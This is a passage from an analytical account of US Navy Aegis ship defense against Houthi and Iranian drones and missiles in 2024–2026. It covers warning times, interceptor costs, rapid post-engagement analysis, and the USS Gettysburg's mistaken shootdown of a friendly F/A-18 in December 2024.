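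Drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles leave a crew very different amounts of time to respond. In this table, the drone's speed and height are assumptions. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives a speed of about 1,100 kilometers per hour for a Houthi cruise missile. The ballistic missile's speed and warning time come from officers interviewed in a CBS broadcast, transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*.

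| Weapon | Speed (meters per second) | Distance when the ship detects it | Time until it arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone at 100 meters altitude | 50 | 57 kilometers | 19 minutes |
| Cruise missile at 5 meters | 306 | 25 kilometers | 82 seconds |
| Ballistic missile | 1,340 | 80 to 160 kilometers | 1 to 2 minutes |

A crew has plenty of time to shoot at a single drone but needs much of it to confirm that the track is not an airplane. In a mixed attack of 18 drones and three missiles, identifying the drones can occupy the watchstanders while a missile comes over the horizon.

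Sharing the defense between ships and fighters left each ship with fewer targets. Even without the fighters, four ships facing 21 weapons would have had about five each to engage. But using fighters also put friendly aircraft in the same airspace as the drones, and in December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg mistakenly shot down a friendly fighter.

CENTCOM did not say how many weapons the Houthis had launched, how much warning each ship had, or which ship or aircraft destroyed which target. The engagement was the best available test of several Aegis ships against a mixed raid, but the published account lacks the detail to show how well they divided the targets among themselves.

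### USS Gravely and the last layer

Three weeks later, at about 11:30 p.m. on January 30, the Houthis fired one antiship cruise missile toward the Red Sea. CENTCOM announced that Gravely had shot it down without injuries or damage, but did not name the weapon. Four officials then told CNN that the ship's Phalanx gun had destroyed the missile about a mile away. A senior defense official confirmed to Military Times that the ship had used Phalanx and that the missile had come within a nautical mile (*A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024).

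At 306 meters per second, the missile would have covered a nautical mile in six seconds. Destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, according to TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. At the same speed, a missile would take about 42 seconds to cover eight miles.

Nobody has explained publicly how the missile got so close. If it came over the horizon at 25 kilometers, it was in view for about 76 seconds before the gun destroyed it. By the earlier calculations, a crew that took 45 seconds to fire manually could still have intercepted a missile this fast about 8 kilometers away, so slow manual firing alone probably doesn't explain it. The radar may have detected the missile late, a watchstander may have dismissed it as clutter, or an interceptor may have missed. The crew may also have expected it to pass by. The Maritime Executive's *Houthi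 Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024) notes that CENTCOM did not say whether the Houthis had aimed at Gravely.

The official who spoke to Military Times denied that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated. If the missile was an ordinary one, it probably got close because of a fault or bad luck on the ship's side, and another ordinary missile could get as close.

With so few seconds left, Phalanx was probably in its own automatic mode, though no official has confirmed this. The gun's success is evidence for having several layers of defense, but it doesn't show that the Aegis missiles worked that night.

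### Harder attacks later in 2024

McLane described the early attacks as mostly cheap drones and cruise missiles fired at irregular intervals. From late January 2024 the Houthis used more antiship ballistic missiles, which nobody had fired in combat before this campaign, and drones that searched assigned areas for targets. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the Eisenhower's group, told CBS that an unarmed drone often appeared five or ten minutes before a missile. His staff concluded that the Houthis were using the drones to aim the missiles, which made even an unarmed drone a threat.

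The heaviest attack on a single destroyer for which the Navy has given numbers came on November 11, 2024, as Spruance sailed south through the Bab el-Mandeb strait. By McLane's account, the crew successfully engaged three ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and seven drones. The Houthis had fired the ballistic missiles on a depressed trajectory, a flatter path that shortens a missile's flight and brings it over the horizon later.

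Holzer and Cichon list five ballistic and three cruise missiles fired at Spruance and the destroyer Stockdale on November 12. This is probably the same attack, with the missiles fired at Stockdale included in the count. They list two more attacks on Stockdale and the destroyer O'Kane over the next month.

### Seconds to decide, and in which mode

Justin Smith, who commanded Mason in 2024, told CBS that the ship detected a ballistic missile one to two minutes before it would arrive. Smith then had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do. Jeremy Robertson, Carney's captain, gave Nieberg a similar range of 9 to 20 seconds "from start to finish". In that time Carney's crew had to work out whether the missile was coming toward them and within range of their weapons, and make sure nobody was on deck.

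Suppose the crew has one minute of warning, so the missile is 80 kilometers away, and the interceptor averages 680 meters per second as before. If the ship fires after 15 seconds, the interceptor meets the missile about 20 kilometers away. If it misses, the crew can try again by launching a second interceptor at once. If the ship first fires after 45 seconds, the interceptor meets the missile 7 kilometers away, and the crew has no time for a second attempt.

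Neither captain named an engagement mode, and the Navy has not said publicly which modes any of these ships used. Robertson also declined to discuss particular weapons. Naval News' *USS Carney Commander Comments on Destroyer Repairs and "Battle Luck"* cites operational security as the reason for withholding details of the engagements.

The captains' accounts only hint at which mode their ships used. In the Dahlgren demonstration, a manual engagement took well under a minute and a Semi-Auto engagement less than half as long. A complete engagement in 9 to 20 seconds would fit Semi-Auto or Auto SM better than manual mode, but Robertson may have been timing only the decision, which would fit any of the three. Both captains described people deciding, which counts against Auto-Special for those shots. However, Robertson also spoke of needing complete confidence in the systems that "make sure that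 the ship is protecting itself", which would be consistent with Auto-Special.

Without knowing which modes the ships used, nobody outside the Navy can use the Red Sea fighting as evidence that Aegis must be allowed to fire by itself, or that people can always decide in time.

The times are so short that the tactical action officer has to be ready to shoot without waiting for the captain. A captain asleep in a cabin can't reach the combat information center in nine seconds. Robertson said he needed "100% confidence" in these officers.

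### Rounds fired and what they cost

TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* reports the surface fleet's totals for the previous 15 months, which McLane gave in January 2025.

| Round | Number fired |
| --- | --- |
| SM-2 | 120 |
| SM-6 | 80 |
| Evolved Sea Sparrow and SM-3 together | 20 |
| 5-inch shells | 160 |

CSIS estimated that ships fired 16 to 19 SM-3s at Iranian missiles in April and October 2024. If the third row includes those shots, ships fired at most four Evolved Sea Sparrows, and nearly all the missiles fired at Houthi weapons were SM-2s and SM-6s.

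*Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) reports that the Navy fired 220 missiles and 160 shells in 380 engagements. Since 220 and 160 add up to 380, someone probably counted rounds as engagements. McLane also said ships were using about two rounds per incoming missile, which would be impossible if every round were a separate engagement.

The number of targets is also uncertain. TWZ reports that Navy ships, aircraft and submarines engaged more than 400 drones and missiles. Two weeks later Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's deputy commander, said that US forces had shot down 480 drones alone, according to Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025). His figure may be higher because it covers all US forces.

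An SM-2 costs roughly $2.4 million, according to Navy Leaders. CBS News put the price of a Standard Missile at up to $4 million and that of a Houthi drone at about $10,000. At $2.4 million, one SM-2 costs as much as about 240 drones.

McLane said that captains should not worry about this, and Smith told CBS that no price could be put on the safety of the crew. For a single shot they are right. If a drone has a 10 percent chance of hitting and would do $100 million of damage, the expected loss is $10 million, and a $2.4 million interceptor is a good bargain. (Those figures are invented, but a destroyer and its crew are worth far more than a drone.)

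The number of missiles is a bigger constraint than their price. An Arleigh Burke destroyer carries at most about 90 antiaircraft missiles, according to Task & Purpose's *Sailors on USS Carney recall tense night of combat*. That is enough for about 45 targets at two missiles each, if the ship carries nothing else.

Crews responded by saving their missiles. The Navy had fired about 100 Standard Missiles by February 2024, and about 100 more in the next eleven months. The commander of the Eisenhower's air wing told Janes that ships at first used mostly SM-2s and SM-6s against drones, and that fighters later took over some of the drone intercepts. Carney's crew found that some targets flew predictably enough to engage with the 5-inch gun. O'Kane's crew used their gun to protect a merchant convoy, while off-duty sailors carried shells up from a lower magazine to refill the loader.

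Fighters may not be cheaper, since they have to be in the air and need a carrier nearby, and Clark called using them this way expensive and inefficient. By early 2025 the Navy had tested several new anti-drone systems on destroyers, and McLane expected to deploy some of them soon. McLane was openly dissatisfied with progress on lasers, which would not run out of ammunition.

### How recorded data became new settings

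The Navy's first analysis of a Red Sea engagement took about 40 days. By January 2025 an analysis took about 48 hours, and the Navy had used the process 55 times in 15 months, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025). When Admiral James Kilby, later the Navy's second-ranking officer, was a young fire control officer on a cruiser, the crew mailed Aegis recordings ashore and waited months for the analysis, by which time they generally could not remember what they had done.

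As McLane and Eckstein describe it, the process runs as follows:

1. The ship records what its radar, other sensors and combat system did, and the crew writes a "storyboard" of the engagement from its own point of view.
2. The ship transmits the data ashore. In the past, technicians had to remove the tapes in port and ship them.
3. Analysts at Dahlgren reconstruct the engagement, working around the clock. Other Navy laboratories, the Applied Physics Laboratory and Lockheed Martin also study the data.
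4. The ship gets a reconstruction and advice, and the Navy passes the lessons to other ships.
5. Faults that new settings can't fix go to the programmers, and lessons about tactics go to the schools.

Radar settings were the quickest thing to change. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, whose command develops surface warfare tactics, told Eckstein that the Red Sea's atmosphere made it one of the hardest places in the world for radar. Crews also adjusted the radar to look for the speeds of Houthi weapons instead of those of Chinese or Russian missiles. Defense One reports that in the six to nine hours before an attack in November 2024, Stockdale's crew used analysis from shore at least three times to adjust its radar and tactics.

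Software updates took longer. The Abraham Lincoln carrier group tested the small Aegis updates before the Navy sent them to ships already in the Middle East. Marks reported "a significant increase in capability" but would not say what had changed, so outsiders can't check the claim. Frequent updates also have to work with the rest of the ship's software, and incompatible software caused the problems on Hue City and Vicksburg in 1998. McLane said specialists sometimes flew out to a ship to make sure an update had loaded correctly.

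Marks thought existing tactics were sound and needed changes only "in the margins". Some lessons were about which buttons to press in a given situation. Pressing the wrong ones had delayed the Vincennes's launch in 1988. The Navy put the lessons into a "Red Sea Syllabus" for crews about to deploy. Robertson went from Carney to running the advanced training that destroyers complete before deploying. Crews also taught each other. Smith's sailors invited the crew of the destroyer John S. McCain aboard in Bahrain and replayed Mason's engagements for them, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *Red Sea experience is changing warfare education*.

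Sam Tangredi, a professor at the Naval War College, told Defense One that a good captain should still expect the technology to fail when it is most needed and know how to maneuver when "the missile doesn't come out of the box".

### Was Aegis vindicated?

Burgess called Carney's first battle "a showcase of systems that worked". James Holmes, another professor at the Naval War College, told Defense News that the sensors, fire control and weapons had "performed as advertised". A lot of evidence supports this view. Cooper counted 170 Houthi attacks on American warships, and the Houthis' ballistic missiles flew at about five times the speed of sound, compared with three times for the Soviet Kh-22.

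The raids, however, were far smaller than those Aegis was built for. Spruance faced 13 weapons, seven of them drones, while a Soviet bomber division would have launched 70 or 80 missiles at one carrier group. Firing two interceptors at each of 80 missiles would take 160, or four-fifths of the SM-2s and SM-6s the Navy fired in the 15 months. The ships would have had to launch them within minutes.

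An unbroken record also proves less than it seems to. By the rule used earlier for doctrine tests, no hits in 170 attacks means only that the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ 170, or 1.8 percent per attack. If each missile in a raid of 80 had a 1.8 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one hit would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)⁸⁰ = 0.77

Many attacks involved several weapons, so the rate per weapon was probably lower. But missiles that arrive together are harder to stop than the same number spread over months, and some Houthi weapons would have missed even without any defense. The former destroyer commander who spoke to Ziezulewicz thought luck had played a large part.

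Holmes considered the campaign a strategic failure despite the crews' success, because merchant ships still could not use the route safely. In February 2024, Cooper said that traffic was down by as much as 40 percent on some days. This is a fair criticism of the mission but a weak one of Aegis, which can shoot down missiles near a destroyer but can't assure insurers that merchant ships won't be hit.

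The fighting is good evidence that Aegis, operated by ordinary crews, can find and destroy small groups of modern missiles and drones month after month. Gravely's narrow escape is a reason not to assume it would do as well against a saturation raid.

### Later attacks, to 2026

The Houthi attacks paused in January 2025 during a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas. CENTCOM (2026) said that on May 7, 2026, during the American war with Iran, Iranian forces launched missiles, drones and small boats at the destroyers Truxtun, Rafael Peralta and Mason as they passed through the Strait of Hormuz. None of the ships was hit. CENTCOM did not give the number of weapons or say how the ships defended themselves.

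In June, American forces shot down three attack drones heading toward merchant sailors, according to CENTCOM's *U.S., Partner Forces Defend Against Aggressive Iranian Behavior* (2026). Three days later they shot down four more that Iran had launched toward the strait, CENTCOM reported.

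## USS Gettysburg shoots down a US fighter, 2024

Early on December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18F fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It shot down one and narrowly missed the other. The crew had mistaken both for Houthi antiship cruise missiles. The two aviators in the downed jet ejected without serious injury.

The Navy released its 152-page investigation report in December 2025 but blacked out much of it, including any punishments. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarizes the findings in one sentence, and several news outlets have quoted the readable parts at length.

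Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives the other detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it about ten months before the report came out and relied on unnamed sources.

### A cruiser that had barely worked with its carrier

Gettysburg was the air defense headquarters for the Truman's carrier group, so its captain, Justin Hodges, was in charge of defending all the ships against air attack. That job takes practice with the carrier, but the cruiser had had little. It had returned to sea only in February 2023, after a modernization that began in 2015. The Navy cut a planned ten-day exercise with the group to two days because it was short of refueling ships, according to The Aviationist.

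After the group deployed in September 2024, Gettysburg and the carrier spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart. They worked together on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. Gettysburg arrived in the Red Sea on December 18, three days before the carrier launched its first strikes on Yemen.

Nobody from Gettysburg helped plan those strikes. The carrier's air wing wrote an air defense brief, but the group's air defense commander had not fully approved it and some units never received it. Investigators found that members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand the strike's timing, how the jets would return or how the Houthis might respond.

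### From the strike to the shots

Air Force Times (2025) gives the report's times in UTC, three hours behind Yemen. In Yemeni time, the strike jets took off at about 8 p.m. on December 21. From about 9 p.m. until just after midnight, the ships and jets were without Link 16, the data link they normally use to exchange tracks.

The Houthis responded sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. American ships and aircraft shot down several drones and an antiship cruise missile, according to a CENTCOM statement quoted by Fortune (2024). Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defense. This surprised Hodges, who called his superiors to raise concerns.

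As the jets came back, some radio calls went unacknowledged, and people on Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. The watch in the combat information center was changing. The crew had also shut down part of the SPY-1 radar's coverage to avoid harming the ship's helicopter as it landed, and restored that coverage only shortly before the shooting. Two of the returning F/A-18Fs were labeled "unknown", and the watch team mistook them for missiles.

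At 2:25 a.m. Gettysburg fired an SM-2 at the first jet, a tanker that had been refueling other aircraft and was approaching the carrier to land. The tanker's crew saw the launch and assumed the target was a drone they had been looking for. Then the missile reached the top of its climb and turned toward them. They ejected, and the pilot heard it explode just after his parachute opened.

The crew of the second jet, which had recently refueled from the tanker, saw the explosion and then another SM-2 coming at them. The pilot turned on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. "Give it one more second," the pilot said, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The missile passed about 100 feet behind them.

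Accounts differ on why the missile missed. The aircrew told investigators that its motor burned out and that it exploded when it hit the water. The Associated Press reports that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact, and The Washington Times reports that it deactivated. An SM-2 normally explodes near its target, so a pass at 100 feet without an explosion suggests that someone had disabled the missile. But the missile that the crew aborted in the Dahlgren demonstration blew up in flight. The pilot's burst of speed may also have been enough to save the jet.

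Gettysburg's crew targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

The carrier group's staff also got its first sign of a mistake at 2:25, when a military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain, who could halt any engagement, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so other people apparently tried to stop the shooting.

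An order from the staff would probably have come too late to save the tanker. If the tanker was 10 kilometers from the cruiser, an interceptor averaging 680 meters per second would have reached it in about 15 seconds. But the second launch came about a minute after the first, so a prompt order might have prevented it.

### The state of each safeguard

| Safeguard | What it should have told the crew | Its state that night |
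| --- | --- | --- |
| IFF | That a jet had sent a friendly reply | Intermittent faults: the display showed outdated replies or left out replies in the current military mode |
| Link 16 | Each jet's own report of its position and identity | Degraded for weeks and down for about three hours that evening |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) | What other ships' radars and IFF equipment had found | Down, according to Eyer |
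| SPY-1 | Where each jet had come from | Reduced coverage during the helicopter landing |
| E-2D radar plane | An independent view from above | Its radar had a malfunction |
| Voice reports | What pilots and controllers knew | Some calls unacknowledged; carrier and cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information |
| Flight schedule and return plan | Which jets were still in the air | Poorly understood; people thought all the jets had landed |
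| Watch team | Whether anyone had noticed an error | Changing shifts, short of joint training and possibly tired |

The IFF faults were especially dangerous because the new watch did not know about them. The group was under attack, and Eyer writes that in those conditions ships engage anything they have not positively identified as friendly, so a missing IFF reply made a ship more likely to fire on a jet.

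Eyer also describes a built-in safeguard. Before any launch, the ship automatically sends a query in Mode 5, the encrypted military mode of IFF, and the missile system will not fire at an aircraft that answers correctly. By Eyer's account, the safeguard failed because three software faults in Command and Decision sometimes delayed Mode 5 replies, the jets' Link 16 reports about themselves, and reports from the ship's electronic warfare operators. Nobody had told the crew about these faults, since the Navy does not normally give a ship a list of the known faults in its software.

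The investigation supports much of this. Watchstanders told investigators that Mode 5 replies often failed to appear, and the report lists a problem with the jets' Link 16 reports among the ship's deficiencies. Eyer had also heard that the tanker was not transmitting on Link 16. But if the software was delaying those messages, a jet that was transmitting normally would have seemed to the crew not to be transmitting.

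Eyer says the crew knew CEC was down and failed to report it. The deficiencies quoted by TWZ include "CDEC", which probably means CEC. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's main system for working with other units. The problems affected identification, shared tracking and other functions.

A working CEC might have shown the crew another ship's correct identification of the jet. But watchstanders also reported that IFF replies were failing to match up with CEC's tracks, so the network might have failed to attach that identification to the jet. Eyer's claim that a working CEC would have eliminated the chance of this mistake is therefore too strong.

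The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shooting. That claim is hard to reconcile with the IFF and radar malfunctions that the same article describes.

### Who had the right answer

Eyer describes three people who knew, or had good evidence, that the jet was friendly.

An operator on Gettysburg received a correct Mode 5 reply from the jet. The crew then shut down part of the radar for the helicopter landing. When the radar detected the jet again, someone identified it as a "Vampire", an incoming missile. Eyer does not know why the operator did not object. If the computer had opened a new track, the earlier reply may no longer have been attached to the track, and the operator may not have realized it was the same aircraft.

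Another operator on the cruiser recognized the jet from its radar signals, which a Houthi cruise missile would not produce. The operator apparently reported the identification by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. According to Eyer, the Navy command responsible for the software had known about this fault since 2021.

Several people on the carrier knew the jet was friendly. At least one said so on the air defense radio circuit, but not often or forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

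The passages reporters have quoted from the investigation do not mention these three people, so this part of the story rests on Eyer's sources. Those sources were right about the IFF and Link 16 problems months before the Navy confirmed them, which makes the rest more believable. The investigators also blamed a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. The Navy uses that term for speaking up and persisting when a superior seems to be making a mistake. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), the investigators found people throughout the chain of command who had missed warning signs or not voiced concerns.

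If Eyer is right, the aircraft was correctly identified in at least two places on the ship and one on the carrier. Gettysburg's captain may never have heard an objection, whereas the captain of the Vincennes fired in 1988 even after one officer called out that the aircraft might be an airliner.

### A person decided to fire

The published evidence suggests that a person decided to fire, although the engagement mode is not identified in it. Investigators repeatedly refer to the captain's decision to shoot, and Business Insider quotes them calling "the decisions", in the plural, wrong. They would probably have described an Auto-Special launch differently, since the captain would not have ordered each shot. The crew also targeted the third F/A-18 and then held fire, which is further evidence of human control.

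Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM would all fit these facts. A doctrine statement could also have labeled the jets "unknown" before any person looked at them. The public accounts do not establish whether a watchstander or the computer applied that label.

The jets' speed also matters, but news reports on the investigation do not give it or the jets' height. An F/A-18 slows to about 140 knots for the last part of a carrier landing, while a subsonic antiship missile flies at about 580. If the jets had already slowed to landing speed, that alone should have made the crew doubt that they were missiles, and Aegis would not have fired at them under the invented doctrine statement used earlier, which sets a minimum of 450 knots. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly.

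### The captain and the discipline

The investigators concluded that Hodges's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to him. They found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain awareness. They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him.

They treated the broken equipment as only a partial excuse, because they thought Hodges could have understood both the faults and his crew's lack of proficiency, and done something about them. That standard is fair for problems his own watchstanders had seen many times, but it is harder to apply to software faults that, if Eyer is right, the Navy had not disclosed to the ship.

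The report spreads the blame widely, so Eyer was only partly right in predicting that the Navy would blame the captain and avoid awkward questions about everyone else. In AP's summary, most of the blame falls on the sailors in the combat information center, for poor training and relying too much on technology. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote when he approved the report that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and lack of proficiency.

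Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him, but the Navy also uses "relieve" for scheduled handovers. The Washington Times reports that he had completed a standard two-year tour, and Eyer writes that the Navy did not fire him.

A senior Navy official said that everyone involved had faced some action. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, the actions ranged from losing a watch qualification to administrative proceedings under military law. The official refused to publish the results, so outsiders can't judge whether the penalties matched the findings.

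The secrecy had already caused trouble within the air wing. Investigators found that the aviators were upset because they saw no accountability and no effort to prevent another shooting. CENTCOM's first statement mentioned only the jet that Gettysburg hit, but in January 2025 Admiral James Kilby acknowledged that the ship had fired on "F/A-18s", Breaking Defense reported. Details from the aircrews also reached social media.

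### Repairs and training

The Navy traced the IFF fault and found that it also affected ships other than cruisers. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. That sum also covers software faults found on other ships, more than 30 of which had fought in the region. A Navy officer told reporters that the service was still working on the remaining faults.

The Navy's surface warfare training organization started 15 initiatives, which the officer did not list. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is supposed to use lessons from such accidents in future training. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of Navy units. These measures fit the causes the investigators found, but the Navy has not published evidence that crews now identify returning aircraft more reliably. The senior official told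 reporters he could not say with full confidence that the Navy had addressed everything.

### Which change would have prevented the shot?

The investigators did not choose one. They wrote that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the engagement.

Telling the new watch about the IFF faults would have been the simplest change. Suppose that nine returning jets approach the ship for every missile. If the ship normally fails to show a reply from 1 percent of friendly jets, the probability that a track without a reply is a missile is

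1 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.01) = 0.92

If faulty equipment hides the replies of half the friendly jets, the probability is

1 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 0.18

These numbers are invented, but they show that the same "unknown" symbol can mean a probable missile on one night and a probable friend on another. A crew that knew about the fault would have had a strong reason to check further. But the calculation also depends on knowing that jets are still in the air, and people on Gettysburg thought they had all landed. To someone who believes that, a missing reply looks just as threatening when the IFF is broken as when it works.

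A Mode 5 reply that reached Command and Decision and stayed attached to the track would have corrected both mistakes. It would have identified a jet that nobody expected, and according to Eyer it would have blocked the launch even if everyone in the room was convinced the target was a missile. Fixing the IFF fault is therefore the change most likely to have prevented the shot, though this conclusion depends partly on Eyer's description of the block, which the Navy has not publicly confirmed.

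Without new software, the best remaining chance of preventing the shootdown was to radio the carrier, where people knew whether any aircraft were approaching to land. Asking would have taken several seconds, a serious delay if the track had been a missile. The answer would also have had to get through on a busy circuit, where at least one person had already said that the jet was friendly.
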